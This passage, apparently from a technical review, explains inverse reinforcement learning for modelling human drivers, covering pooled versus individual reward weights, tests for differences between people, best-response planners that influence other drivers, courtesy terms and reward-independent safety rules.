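Two drivers with the same θ can differ in skill, or at least in consistency, which β represents. To explain the gap at 2 seconds, the bold half would need a β about fifteen times lower than the cautious half's. Both halves would then yield 50 percent of the time at the same delay, where yielding and holding speed are equally good. At longer delays, where holding speed is better, the bold half would yield more often than the cautious half. In the table the cautious half yields more at every delay, so a difference in β alone can't explain those rates.

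Differences in belief are harder to rule out. Suppose the bold drivers share the cautious drivers' θ_close of 5.50 but, as in the previous section's example, expect merging cars to back off half the time. This halves the penalty they expect, so their predicted yielding rates match the table almost perfectly. The recordings alone aren't enough to distinguish this from a real difference in θ_close. But if the robot never backs off and drivers have time to learn this, the mistaken drivers will start yielding 95 percent of the time at a delay of 2 seconds, while drivers who really mind close passes less will not.

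In the tennis study from the previous section, Anderson and colleagues argue that players serve suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted. Rawat and Rust cite a similar conclusion by Mu and colleagues (2025) about people in laboratory experiments, but add that relatively little work distinguishes an inability to optimise from irrational beliefs.

Situations can also differ in ways that the features leave out. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel decision models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a flexible reward can absorb observation errors and options that weren't available to the traveller. For example, a driver who couldn't brake because a lorry was close behind her will look bold. This difference comes from the situation rather than the driver, so it should disappear when she merges with nobody behind her.

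People also perceive and move differently. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) simulated pedestrians and drivers at a real zebra crossing. The simulated people learned by trial and error, and each had different limits on how accurately they could see and how freely they could change speed. Wang and colleagues had previously fitted such limits to each participant in a laboratory, which took many trials per person. They had too little data from the crossing for that, so they estimated the distribution of limits across the population and drew each simulated person's limits from it. The model with both kinds of limit was the most realistic of the four they compared. Some differences between people that an IRL fit would attribute to θ may therefore come from how they see or move.

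### One goal, several levels of competence

Sometimes the analyst has good reason to think that people share a goal but differ in how well they pursue it, for example when operators of mixed ability teach a robot the same task. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, developed a method for this case that assumes a shared reward but allows competence to vary.

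The analyst declares for each demonstrator k a number εₖ, the most reward that this person could be losing compared with the best possible behaviour. A reward function is feasible if it satisfies

(best achievable expected reward) − (expected reward of demonstrator k) ≤ εₖ, for every k

Each demonstrator rules out some rewards, and the feasible set contains the rewards that none of them rule out. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it, as long as the earlier bounds stay the same.

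A single merge shows how the bounds work. Let D = θ_close − 2 × θ_delay, the advantage of yielding at a delay of 2 seconds. A driver who yields 95 percent of the time loses 0.05 × D on average if yielding is better, and 0.95 × |D| if it is worse. If the analyst declares that this driver loses at most 0.1, D must lie between −0.11 and 2. A second driver yields 55 percent of the time, and the analyst declares her less competent, with a bound of 0.5. This restricts D to between −0.91 and 1.11. Together they leave −0.11 to 1.11. If the analyst had given the second driver a bound of 0.1 as well, the upper limit would have dropped to 0.22. The declared competence therefore does much of the work. (Kim and colleagues also fix the overall scale of the rewards, since a bound of 0.1 would otherwise mean nothing.)

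The method can provably recover rewards under which the best behaviour is optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to behaving that way. This requires every seriously wrong reward to conflict with at least one demonstrator's bound.

Kim and colleagues' main test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts to the goal. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the other 19. They compared their method with a maximum entropy fit that used one reward and the same β for everyone. They scored each recovered reward by how far the best behaviour under the true reward fell short of optimal under the recovered one, so 0 is a perfect score. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score of the feasible-set method fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the maximum entropy score fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. More data didn't help the maximum entropy fit because each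 new demonstrator also ignored nearly all the portals, and the fit treated what people usually did as what they wanted.

The advantage was smaller but still large when demonstrators became more competent, each knowing one more portal than the last. With 20 demonstrators, the scores were 0.002 and 0.330. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a language model that had to do arithmetic by calling five tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the others. Once all five had contributed, the reward from the feasible-set method ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. The maximum entropy reward did so only 32 percent of the time on average, which is below the 50 percent expected by chance.

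The method has two weaknesses for a robot among strangers. First, it needs a bound on how much reward each demonstrator is losing, which nobody knows for a passing motorist. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown bounds as settings to tune, starting loose and tightening them gradually, but they acknowledge that this is only a heuristic. Second, the method does not reveal whether the demonstrators want different things, because a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies every bound, so the feasible set is never empty. To avoid choosing such a useless reward, Kim and colleagues pick the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be bad, but this still assumes that the demonstrators have a common goal.

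### Why analysts pool anyway

The best argument for pooling is that each person usually provides very little data. Suppose the 200 merges came from 20 drivers with ten merges each, five at each delay. A driver from the cautious half has a 72 percent chance of yielding all ten times. If she does, her data set no upper limit on θ_close.

The standard errors from all 200 merges were 0.41 for θ_delay and 0.71 for θ_close. One driver's ten merges are a twentieth of the data, so the standard errors of an estimate from them are about 4.5 times as large, or 1.8 and 3.2. The pooled estimate of θ_close is 2.2 too low for the cautious drivers and 0.5 too high for the bold ones. Both errors are smaller than 3.2, so the pooled estimate is probably closer to the truth for a typical driver than an estimate from her own merges, even though one half of the population minds close passes twice as much as the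 other.

A robot often meets people only once. If it has no information about the driver in the next lane, 75 percent is the right probability that she will yield at 2 seconds, because she is equally likely to come from either half. Knowing that the population has two halves doesn't change that first prediction in a situation like those in the data, but it matters when the robot sees her act a second time or faces a delay that nobody recorded.

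A single θ also keeps planning simple, since the planner has to predict only one distribution of responses to each of its options. (The next section covers what this simplicity can cost.)

Using real traffic data, Huang and colleagues fitted one reward function to 150 short stretches of driving from 20 vehicles, and a separate one to each of 100 drivers. The average error after 5 seconds was 2.68 metres with the shared reward and 2.07 metres with the personal ones, a statistically significant difference. But the error was 4.99 metres for a model that assumed constant velocity, and 4.50 metres for a standard pair of car-following and lane-changing models. The shared reward therefore achieved about four fifths of the personal rewards' improvement over constant velocity.

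The shared reward was also less sensitive to bad forecasts of the other cars. When Huang and colleagues replaced the cars' recorded motion with forecasts at test time, the error rose less for the shared reward, to 2.72 metres, than for the personal rewards, which rose to 2.32 metres but were still more accurate.

However, the comparison probably overstates the benefit of personal weights. Each driver was on the recorded stretch of road for only 50 to 70 seconds, which the researchers cut into 50 windows of 5 seconds each, so neighbouring windows must overlap heavily. They fitted the weights on 35 randomly chosen windows and tested them on the other 15, so most test windows shared several seconds of driving with the data behind the personal fit. All 50 windows also came from one short trip in the same traffic. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry for that minute would appear to prefer low speeds,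 and her personal weights would predict her driving well without describing her preferences. Testing each driver on a different day would be much more convincing.

### Ten pairs of drivers in an office corridor

Morales and Ferreri tested whether shared weights fit people outside the data. Their study also shows what such a test can miss. They wanted two self-driving personal mobility vehicles, each carrying one passenger, to travel side by side so the passengers could talk.

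The researchers recorded ten pairs of people driving the vehicles by hand around an indoor loop with corridors between 2.24 and 2.60 metres wide. The members of each pair already knew each other and had the same seniority, because differences in status can affect how close people stay. The researchers asked them to drive side by side while talking. Every pair drove in both directions, with and without cones in the way, which gave 409 minutes of data.

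The reward penalises departures from preferred values:

r = −Σₖ θₖ × |φₖ − φₖ*| / σₖ

Here φₖ* is the preferred value of feature k, such as a separation or a speed, and σₖ puts the features on a common scale. Preferred values can depend on the context, such as the curve of the path or the distance to an obstacle, but the weights never change. Morales and Ferreri used maximum entropy IRL only to fit the weights. They fitted one set for everyone, using 900 samples in which the model had to pick the path closest to the one the driver took over the next 3 seconds.

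To test it, they refitted the weights ten times, leaving out a different pair each time, and scored the new weights on the missing pair. The driver's actual choice had an average rank of 0.898, where 1 is the top of the list and 0.5 is chance, and the scores for individual pairs ranged from 0.848 to 0.934. The mean log-likelihood on held-out pairs was −3.360, almost the same as the −3.346 for a fit to all ten. The model typically gave the driver's choice a probability of about 3.5 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for equal weights and 0.8 percent for chance.

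This is good evidence that the weights weren't peculiar to the pairs who supplied the data, but weaker evidence that all pairs have the same preferences. Most candidates that score badly presumably do so for reasons everyone shares, such as drifting out of lane, and a model can rank those low without accounting for differences between pairs. The study also didn't compare the shared weights with separate ones for each pair. And the participants were a narrow population of acquaintances following the same instructions in the same corridor.

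#### Two formations and one preferred distance

The drivers switched every few seconds between two formations, a pattern the reward couldn't represent. In one they rode close together on a diagonal, with a median separation of 0.65 metres across the corridor and 0.68 metres along it. In the other they rode nearly abreast, 1.41 metres apart across the corridor. The reward has a single preferred separation for a given context, so in simulation the planner kept a sideways distance between the two, at about 1.16 metres. In the clear corridor, the standard deviation of this distance was 0.16 metres for the planner and about 0.45 metres for the drivers.

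Every one of the ten pairs used both formations, spending between 38 and 60 percent of its time in the close one, so pooling did not simply average pairs that liked to be close with pairs that didn't. Position along the route explained less than a tenth of the variation. Fitting separate weights for each pair would leave the problem in place, because each estimate would still be a compromise at a distance where the pair seldom rides. A pair that spends 38 percent of its time at 0.65 metres and the rest at 1.41 has an average of 1.12 metres. At 60 percent, the average is 0.95 metres.

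Changing the weight on separation wouldn't help either, since that only controls how strictly the vehicle keeps to the preferred distance. The population assumption fails here in treating preferences as constant over time. Morales and Ferreri say that reproducing the behaviour would take a second formation and a rule for switching, and that their data don't supply such a rule.

The held-out test revealed none of this because the held-out pair alternated just as the other nine did, so the model made the same mistake on everyone.

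#### From fitted weights to a working planner

Several weights in the final planner are not the ones IRL produced. Morales and Ferreri explain that a fit that ranks options at a single instant can't capture effects that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. The final weights are 6.00 for sideways position in the lane, 3.00 each for speed and for heading along the lane, 2.00 for separation, 1.91 for distance from the path, 1.05 for acceleration, 0.95 for progress and 0.53 for the partner's bearing. The round numbers look hand-set, but this is only a guess. Four other terms, which describe the vehicles' relative motion and position, have a weight of zero. Morales and Ferreri note that separation and bearing already determine where one vehicle is relative to the other.

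The adjustments matter for interpreting the results, because the score of 0.898 belongs to the fitted weights and the closed-loop results belong to the adjusted ones. In those simulations, both vehicles planned for themselves and reacted to each other. The table gives the share of time in conversational formation, which means that the partner was less than 2 metres away and within 25 degrees of being directly alongside:

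| Condition | Human drivers | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Clear corridor, anticlockwise | 52.9% | 81.2% |
| Clear corridor, clockwise | 56.0% | 91.5% |
| Cones, anticlockwise | 34.0% | 60.5% |
| Cones, clockwise | 36.0% | 68.9% |

Neither vehicle hit a wall or a cone in these 24 runs or in 24 more with new arrangements of cones. We can infer little about θ from this, because separate safety rules block any move from which the vehicle couldn't brake in time, whatever its reward. In two of the runs with new arrangements, one vehicle was still waiting for the other to reverse out of a corner when time ran out.

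The planner drove like the people it learned from only in its speed. The researchers measured how far each human pair's behaviour was from that of the other nine pairs, then compared the typical human distance with the planner's distance from the drivers. In the clear corridor, the planner's sideways gap differed from the drivers' by 0.27 to 0.28 metres, while a typical pair's differed from the other pairs' by 0.08 to 0.09 metres.

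The compromise did no harm for this purpose. The drivers were in conversational formation only 29 percent of the time in the close formation, compared with 56 percent in the wide one, so a vehicle that never moves into the close formation serves its passengers better. The same estimate would work less well for predicting a human partner's movements. A robot using it would predict that the partner stays about 1.16 metres away, and would be wrong every few seconds.

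### Google's route model

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, built the route recommender mentioned in the first section. Most of its 360 million parameters are adjustments to individual road segments, and none is specific to an individual traveller. The model has separate rewards for different regions, and the researchers treated cars and two-wheelers separately, so the model assumes that everyone who drives the same kind of vehicle in the same region has the same reward.

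The demonstrations were trips that people made while using the app for navigation. For car trips worldwide, the model's best route matched the traveller's route, segment for segment, 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent for a method that used travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. This is a large gain for a mature product, though about half the trips still didn't match.

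It isn't clear how many of those mismatches come from differences between people. Suppose 60 percent of travellers between two places always prefer the fast route and 40 percent always prefer the scenic one. A model that recommends the same route to everyone can't match more than 60 percent of the trips, however much data it has. But the limit would be the same if every traveller took the scenic route on 40 percent of days. More trips would reduce the sampling error in θ, but an analyst could only tell these two cases apart by knowing which trips were made by the same person. The researchers had removed identifying information from their data.

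They also divided the data by date, training on one part of a two-week period and evaluating on the other. Many commuters probably appear in both parts. Tran and colleagues note that held-out trips measure predictive performance only for the population, network and actions in the data. They also note that repeated trips by the same person are correlated because travellers differ in persistent ways, so 110 million trips contain less information about the range of human preferences than trips by 110 million different travellers would.

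Barnes and colleagues tested transfer between places. Models trained in one region were less accurate in others, which they interpret as evidence of local preferences. Local road conditions and map errors could also contribute. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment. The reward improves recommendations by compensating for the map error, but it doesn't show that Nottingham drivers have different preferences.

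Pooling data across people suits a service that has to recommend one good route to a user it knows nothing about. The researchers suggest personalisation as a next step, possibly using a model with both shared and individual parameters.

### How to test the assumption

An analyst needs to know which choices came from the same person, and needs several choices from each. With only one merge per driver at a delay of 2 seconds, a population in which everyone yields 75 percent of the time produces exactly the same data as one that is half 95 percent and half 55 percent. No sample size can distinguish them. With two merges per driver, the difference begins to show:

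| Two merges by the same driver | Everyone at 75% | Half at 95%, half at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Yields both times | 56% | 60% |
| Yields once | 38% | 30% |
| Never yields | 6% | 10% |

The following procedure needs nothing beyond such repeated observations and an ordinary fitting program.

1. **Hold out people.** Divide the data by person, so that nobody appears in both the training and the test set, and refit until everyone has been left out once. Compare the scores with those for new trips by people who were in the training set. A large drop means that the estimate depends on whom the analyst happened to record. Report each person's score as well as the average. If the two halves of the merging example are equally common in every training and test set, the pooled fit will predict the average yielding rate correctly, and only the individual scores will reveal that it fits the bold drivers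 much worse.

2. **Compare the spread between people with the spread within them.** If 40 drivers make ten merges each at a delay of 2 seconds, and everyone yields 75 percent of the time, the number of times each driver yields should have a variance of 10 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 1.9. With the two halves the variance is 5.5, nearly three times as large. When the situations vary, the analyst can shuffle the recorded choices among drivers who faced the same situation, recalculate the variance, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real variance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the drivers differ by more than chance.

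3. **Look for changes within each person.** Fit the early and late recordings separately, and plot each person's distances and speeds. Two peaks in one person's plot, like the two formations in the corridor, are a warning that a single preferred value will fall between them. The first two steps can't detect this if everyone alternates in the same way.

4. **Fit several types and compare.** Fit one θ, then two, then three, and see which version best predicts people it wasn't fitted to. Software for this already exists: *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a method from 2011 that alternates between sorting demonstrations into groups and fitting a reward to each group, and a later one that doesn't need the number of groups in advance.

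In the fourth step, the analyst must score all of a held-out person's choices together, by calculating their joint probability under each type and averaging over the types in proportion to how common they are. Choosing the best type for each person after looking at her choices gives the model with more types an unfair advantage. Scoring each choice separately puts that model at a disadvantage, because it discards the correlation between a person's choices that distinguishes the models. For example, the probability that someone never yields in two merges is 0.06 under the one-type model and 0.10 under the two-type model, but both models give a 0.75 probability of yielding in any single merge.

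If two types fit the data better than one, the analyst should check whether they differ in reward. She can fit a version in which the types share θ and differ only in β, and another that adds a feature for the difference in circumstances most likely to explain the gap, such as a car close behind. Testing whether the types differ in beliefs requires an experiment. In a simulator, researchers can show both groups a merging car that never backs off, give them time to learn this, and measure the yielding rates again. If the gap closes, the two groups had the same θ.

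## Planning with a fixed estimate

Many robots plan with a fixed estimate of the reward parameters θ and never update it while driving. If the robot uses θ as its own objective, the resulting driving has to suit its passenger. If θ describes another person, the robot has to predict how that person will react to an action it hasn't taken yet.

### The estimate as the robot's own objective

In 2015 Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard proposed that a car should learn its driving style from its user. The user drives the car by hand, and IRL finds the weights on features such as acceleration and distance to other cars that best reproduce the user's trajectories. In autonomous mode, the car follows the trajectory that scores best under those weights. According to Ilievski's summary in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles for Demonstration*, the argument is that passengers will feel comfortable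 and accept the car only if its style is similar to theirs.

A car that maximises the reward given by θ does not behave exactly like the person it was estimated from. The pooled weights from the 200 merges are θ_close = 3.30 and θ_delay = 1.10. When another driver wants to merge ahead of a robot that uses these weights, a 2-second delay has a penalty of 2.2 and a close pass has a penalty of 3.3, so the robot always yields. The drivers in the data yielded 75 percent of the time. The planner leaves out the variation that the model treats as noise. This is an improvement if the variation came from carelessness, but if some drivers held their speed because a lorry was close behind, the robot ignores a good reason not to brake.

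*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people want an autonomous car to drive in their own style. Fifteen students drove a simulated route of 9.6 miles with 14 tasks, such as merging between two cars and turning left at a light. In a later session, they rode as passengers through six of the tasks, which the researchers combined into four tests. Each student experienced every test in four styles: their own recorded driving, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had demonstrated. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks to stop students from recognising their own driving. The students then rated each ride on 7-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

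The researchers also scored each style's defensiveness from features such as following distance, braking distance before a junction and turning speed. Of the 15 students, 13 had driving styles that scored between the aggressive and defensive styles. As passengers, the students tended to prefer a style significantly more defensive than their own. Their preferred style correlated strongly with the style they believed was theirs, but that belief correlated little with how they actually drove. Preferences also varied by driving task.

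Fifteen students are a small and unusual sample, and they sat in front of a projection screen, so they felt no acceleration. A later survey with 46 questions had a similar result. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that most people prefer a car that drives like a less aggressive version of themselves, although people who trusted the technology expected one that drives much as they do.

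Since Basu and colleagues replayed the students' driving directly, errors in θ can't explain the result. Better features or more demonstrations would only reproduce the unwanted style more accurately. Basu and colleagues conclude that a car needs another kind of guidance from its user, who may not be able to demonstrate how she wants to be driven. One option is to ask passengers to compare rides and use demonstrations mainly for predicting other drivers.

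### From a two-player game to a best response

Demonstrations are the right kind of data for prediction, but the other driver's behaviour depends on what the robot does, and the robot's best plan depends on her behaviour. Game theory models this as a two-player game in which each player's reward depends on both players' actions. In principle, a robot could solve the game and assume that the driver has solved it too.

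Dragan gives three reasons against this. First, the computation is intractable. Second, if the players have different rewards, the game has many equilibria (pairs of plans in which neither player gains by changing only her own), and the robot can't tell which one the driver has in mind. Third, people don't make everyday decisions by solving games.

Even in its simplest form, the merging example has two equilibria when the driver has the pooled weights. Either the robot merges and she yields, or she holds her speed and the robot waits. In both cases, neither would do better by changing only their own action. Game theory alone doesn't determine which one will occur.

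The usual replacement assumes that the driver takes the robot's plan as given and chooses her best response to it. If u_R is the robot's sequence of controls over the next few steps, u_H is hers, and x₀ is the current state, then

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H; θ)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

R_H is the driver's total reward, which IRL has estimated, and R_R is the robot's. The two optimisations are nested, because the robot must solve the driver's problem for each candidate plan before it can score that plan.

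*Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes this approximation as a leader–follower game, with the robot as leader. In the merging example, the approximation selects the equilibrium in which the robot merges. If the driver were the leader, she would hold her speed and the robot would wait. θ does not determine who leads, so the robot gets the gap only because of the assumption that it commits first.

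### How the driver's action changes with the robot's

To improve a plan step by step, the robot needs the gradient of its own reward:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(du_H*/du_R)

A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle uses only the first term. The second term accounts for her reaction. The derivative du_H*/du_R is the difficult part, because u_H* is the solution to an optimisation problem and has no explicit formula.

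Implicit differentiation gets around this. At her best response, no small change in her controls improves her reward, so the slope is zero:

∂R_H/∂u_H = 0

This stays true when the robot changes its plan slightly, since she adjusts to the new best response. Differentiating both sides with respect to u_R therefore gives

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(du_H*/du_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

and so

du_H*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

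Suppose the robot moves c metres further into a gap than the driver likes, and she restores b metres by braking. Her reward is −θ_brake × b² − θ_gap × (c − b)². The second derivative with respect to b is −2(θ_brake + θ_gap), and the mixed derivative is 2θ_gap, which gives

db*/dc = θ_gap / (θ_brake + θ_gap)

If the two weights are equal, she restores half a metre for every metre the robot takes. Doubling both weights changes nothing, so this planner needs only their ratio, and the choice of β doesn't matter.

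The formula requires a smooth reward with a clear peak, and it describes only small adjustments within one manoeuvre. It can predict how much harder a driver will brake if the robot moves 10 centimetres closer, but not the point at which she gives up on braking and accelerates to close the gap. The search over u_R has the same limitation because it follows the gradient to a nearby peak. A planner choosing between merging ahead and merging behind should therefore start a separate search from each.

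### Replanning at every step

The robot applies only the first control in its plan, observes where both cars have ended up, and solves the problem again from there. This method, called model predictive control, keeps each calculation short and corrects for a driver who did something unexpected.

Dragan reports an experiment in which 234 people on a crowdsourcing site worked with a simulated robot to visit a set of targets as quickly as possible. The robot assumed that each person would follow the best joint plan, but people often didn't. The team finished significantly faster when the robot recalculated the plan after every target the person reached than when the robot kept its original plan, so replanning can make up for a crude model of the person.

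However, replanning updates the positions of the cars but not θ. If a bold driver holds her speed, the robot detects that she is closer than expected but still predicts that she is about to brake, and it will predict the same at the next step. Replanning helps only if the robot still has room to back out when it changes its plan.

### Influencing drivers in a simulator

Sadigh and colleagues built the best-known planner of this kind in 2016. They fitted the human reward to one driver's demonstrations in a simulator, using the usual driving features and Levine and Koltun's local approximation. The robot then used that driver's weights for everyone, without updating them.

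To see whether the robot could influence people, the researchers gave it two kinds of reward. In the control condition, it was rewarded for driving fast and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, they added a term for something the human driver should do, and left the planner to find out how to bring it about:

- **Slowing down.** The extra term penalised the square of the human's speed. Starting in the next lane, the robot merged in front of her so that she would brake.
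- **Changing lanes.** The extra term rewarded the human for being further left, or further right. The robot, which was ahead of her in the same lane, placed itself across two lanes so that she would move to the free one.
- **Crossing first.** The extra term rewarded the human for going first at a junction. The robot backed up slightly, which made it safer for her to go.

The planner chose these manoeuvres because its model of the human predicted that they would work. Nobody had programmed them as signals. The robot also merged in front of people when its only goal was to reach its destination quickly.

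Ten licensed drivers then replaced the simulated driver, using a steering wheel and pedals with a view of the road from above. They drove significantly slower when the robot tried to slow them down, moved further to the left or right as intended, and went first at the junction significantly more often. The p-value was below 0.0001 for every effect except the move to the right, where it was below 0.001. On average, people moved in the predicted direction but did not match the simulated driver, which always gave the best response.

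The study is good evidence that a planner can influence strangers using one other person's weights, but weaker evidence that the weights were accurate. This is because almost any model in which drivers avoid collisions predicts that they will brake when a car cuts in, and the two conditions changed the robot's goal but not the human model. (A later section compares this kind of planner with ones that have no reward model.) The researchers note that drivers differ and that an important next step is to plan with the probabilities of different reactions instead of only the most likely one.

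### The merging decision

A numerical version of the merging example shows why probabilities matter. Suppose merging is worth +1 to the robot if the driver yields and −5 if she doesn't, while waiting is worth 0. If she yields with probability p, the expected value of merging is

p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

The robot should therefore merge only if p is above 5/6, or 83 percent.

For a merge that delays the driver by 2 seconds, the prediction depends on whether the robot can tell the cautious half of the population from the bold half:

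| Driver | Probability of yielding | Expected value of merging | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (pooled estimate) | 75% | −0.50 | Wait |
| Cautious | 95% | +0.70 | Merge |
| Bold | 55% | −1.70 | Wait |

With the pooled estimate, the robot always waits and gains nothing. If it knew each driver's type, it would merge ahead of the cautious drivers and gain 0.70 in half of its encounters, or 0.35 per encounter on average. More recordings would not help a robot that uses the pooled estimate, since they would only confirm the 75 percent figure.

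How much the robot loses by not knowing a driver's type depends on where the probabilities fall relative to the threshold. If the merge delayed the driver by only 1 second, the pooled probability would be 90 percent and the robot would merge ahead of everyone, for an average gain of 0.40. Knowing the types would add less than 0.1, because merging ahead of a bold driver would then be only slightly worse than waiting.

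A best-response planner does much worse than the pooled robot that waits. Under the pooled weights, the driver's best response to a 2-second delay is to yield, so the planner treats yielding as certain, expects +1 and merges every time. It loses 0.50 per encounter. It would still merge ahead of the bold half if it knew each driver's type. Their weights are θ_close = 2.76 and θ_delay = 1.28, so a 2-second delay has a penalty of 2.56 and yielding is their best response too. The same weights imply that they refuse 45 percent of the time, but the planner considers only their best response, so it would lose 1.70 on average when merging ahead of them.

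### Drivers who don't know the plan

The 2016 planner's best-response model assumes that the driver correctly anticipates every control the robot will apply over the planning horizon, although she sees only a car that has begun to drift towards her lane. The researchers defend this assumption by keeping the horizon short enough for people to extrapolate the robot's motion.

That seems reasonable for the next second or so, but less so for the decision to yield, which depends on what the driver expects several steps later. If she thinks the robot may back off, she has less reason to brake, and the earlier example of mistaken beliefs showed how much this can lower the yielding rate. With a short horizon, the robot may also begin a merge without having considered how the merge will end.

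The robot's own behaviour can also make the recordings out of date, because people adapt to it. A driver who has let several robots in may leave less space for the next one. In the merging decision, the cautious half's rate of yielding can fall from 95 percent to 83 percent before merging ahead of them stops being worthwhile, and a robot with a fixed estimate wouldn't detect when that happened. Adaptation can also help the robot, since drivers who learn that it never backs off may yield more often.

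### Relying on other people's brakes

According to Sadigh, plans that influence other drivers are more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) are more worried. They observe in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that cars that planned around predicted motion were too timid, while cars that account for people's reactions have started to cut people off and to inch forward at junctions to go first.

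The gap example shows how this happens. Suppose the robot earns c for moving c metres further into the gap and loses half the square of whatever space is still missing after the driver has braked. If it treats her as an obstacle that won't react, its best choice is c = 1. If it expects her to restore half of what it takes, its best choice is c = 4. The robot's reward then depends on whether she does what the model predicts:

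| | Robot takes 1 metre | Robot takes 4 metres |
|---|---|---|
| She restores half | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| She doesn't brake | 0.50 | −4.00 |

The second plan is better only if she is paying attention. The robot's safety margin depends on her braking, so an error in θ that would barely affect a cautious planner can be dangerous here.

Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, measured how small such an error can be. They assumed that a person's true total reward for any course of events differs from the learned one by less than δ, and looked for the human behaviour within this limit that is worst for the robot. They proved that it is enough to consider every action whose learned reward is within 2δ of the best, without searching over every possible reward function. The limit is 2δ because the true reward might be δ higher than the learned one for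 an action and δ lower for all the others, which is just enough to make that action the person's best choice.

With the pooled weights and a 2-second delay, the reward for yielding is 1.1 higher than the reward for holding speed. A driver could therefore prefer to hold her speed if δ exceeds 0.55.

In the researchers' simulations, a collision became possible at δ = 0.11 when the robot changed lanes and at only 0.025 when it crossed a junction. To estimate δ, they asked a person to choose between pairs of trajectories 100 times and compared the answers with the learned reward. They settled on δ = 0.1, at a stated confidence level of 0.74. This is just below the collision threshold for the lane change but four times the threshold for the junction. The bound is uncertain because people's answers about trajectories may not match how they drive. The researchers acknowledge this by citing the study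 of passengers' preferences.

### Courtesy terms

One reply to the problem of aggressive planning is to change what the robot wants. Sun and colleagues add a courtesy term to its cost:

robot's cost = its own cost + λ × max(0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the alternative)

A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and λ sets how courteous the robot is. The "alternative" is a more favourable situation for the driver, and the researchers consider three versions: the robot isn't there, the robot does everything it can to help her, or the robot carries on as before. They use the difference between the two costs because counting her whole cost would penalise the robot for inconvenience it hadn't caused, and might make it too timid. Taking the maximum with zero gives the robot no credit for making her better off. The researchers justify this with prospect theory, which holds that people weigh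 losses more heavily than gains.

If the alternative in the gap example is a road without the robot, the robot takes 2 metres instead of 4 with λ = 0.25, and only 1 with λ = 0.75, the same as the planner that expects no reaction. At 2 metres, the robot would neither gain nor lose if the driver didn't brake at all, so the courtesy term also makes it less dependent on her braking.

Sun and colleagues found similar effects in simulation. As λ increased, the robot left a larger gap when it merged, and the simulated driver braked less. When she was initially driving slightly faster, the courteous robot merged behind her, while the selfish one accelerated and cut in. At a junction, the selfish robot turned left across her path and forced her to brake, but the courteous one waited in the middle until she had passed. Real drivers also seem to care about courtesy, since adding the courtesy term to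 an IRL model brought its predicted trajectories significantly closer to recorded traffic.

In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) tested a related planner with 21 participants in a simulator. The robot and the human each had to merge into the other's lane, and a "selfishness factor" set how much weight the robot gave to the human's reward. They tried six settings, and both drivers merged sooner when the factor balanced the two rewards, so weighing the human's reward doesn't necessarily slow the robot down.

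A courtesy term adds the driver's cost, multiplied by λ, to the robot's. Its weakness is that the size of the weights IRL fits to a driver depends partly on how consistently she chooses, so the robot will count consistent drivers' costs more heavily. The designer also has to choose λ carefully. In the merging decision, a merge adds about 2.7 on average to a cautious driver's cost, so any λ above 0.26 cancels the robot's gain of 0.70 and the robot goes back to waiting for everyone.

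Making a robot courteous does not protect anyone if its estimate of θ is wrong. A robot that overestimates how readily a driver will brake will also underestimate how much trouble it will cause her.

### Safety rules that don't depend on θ

A hard safety rule, such as the braking rule in Morales and Ferreri's planner, excludes plans regardless of their reward. A rule for merging might let the robot begin only if it can still return to its lane when the driver keeps her speed.

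Such a rule can make the robot more useful as well as safer. Suppose that backing out of a failed merge carries a penalty of 0.5 instead of 5. The expected value of merging becomes p − 0.5(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 33 percent. The robot can then begin a merge ahead of any driver. With the pooled estimate it gains 0.63 per encounter, more than it gained without an escape route even when it knew every driver's type. Knowing the types would add nothing, since even the bold half yields more than 33 percent of the time.

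The result depends on the robot noticing a refusal in time and on the lane behind it staying free. A designer can make the rule strict, by assuming that the driver might do anything, or looser, by considering only actions within 2δ of her best one. The strict rule may prevent the robot from ever merging in dense traffic. The looser rule makes the safety case depend on θ again, so it is only as reliable as the bound on δ. Sadigh and colleagues found the worst case in a quarter of a second on average, fast enough to check a plan before a merge but probably too slow to repeat at every control step.

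### Learning responses without a reward

Some of the newest planners avoid estimating θ by learning people's responses directly. In *ReWAM*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the idea of a best response but argue that rewards for real driving are too hard to specify. They assume instead that the road users in the recordings were responding well to one another, so a neural network can learn from these examples alone how each one responds to the others.

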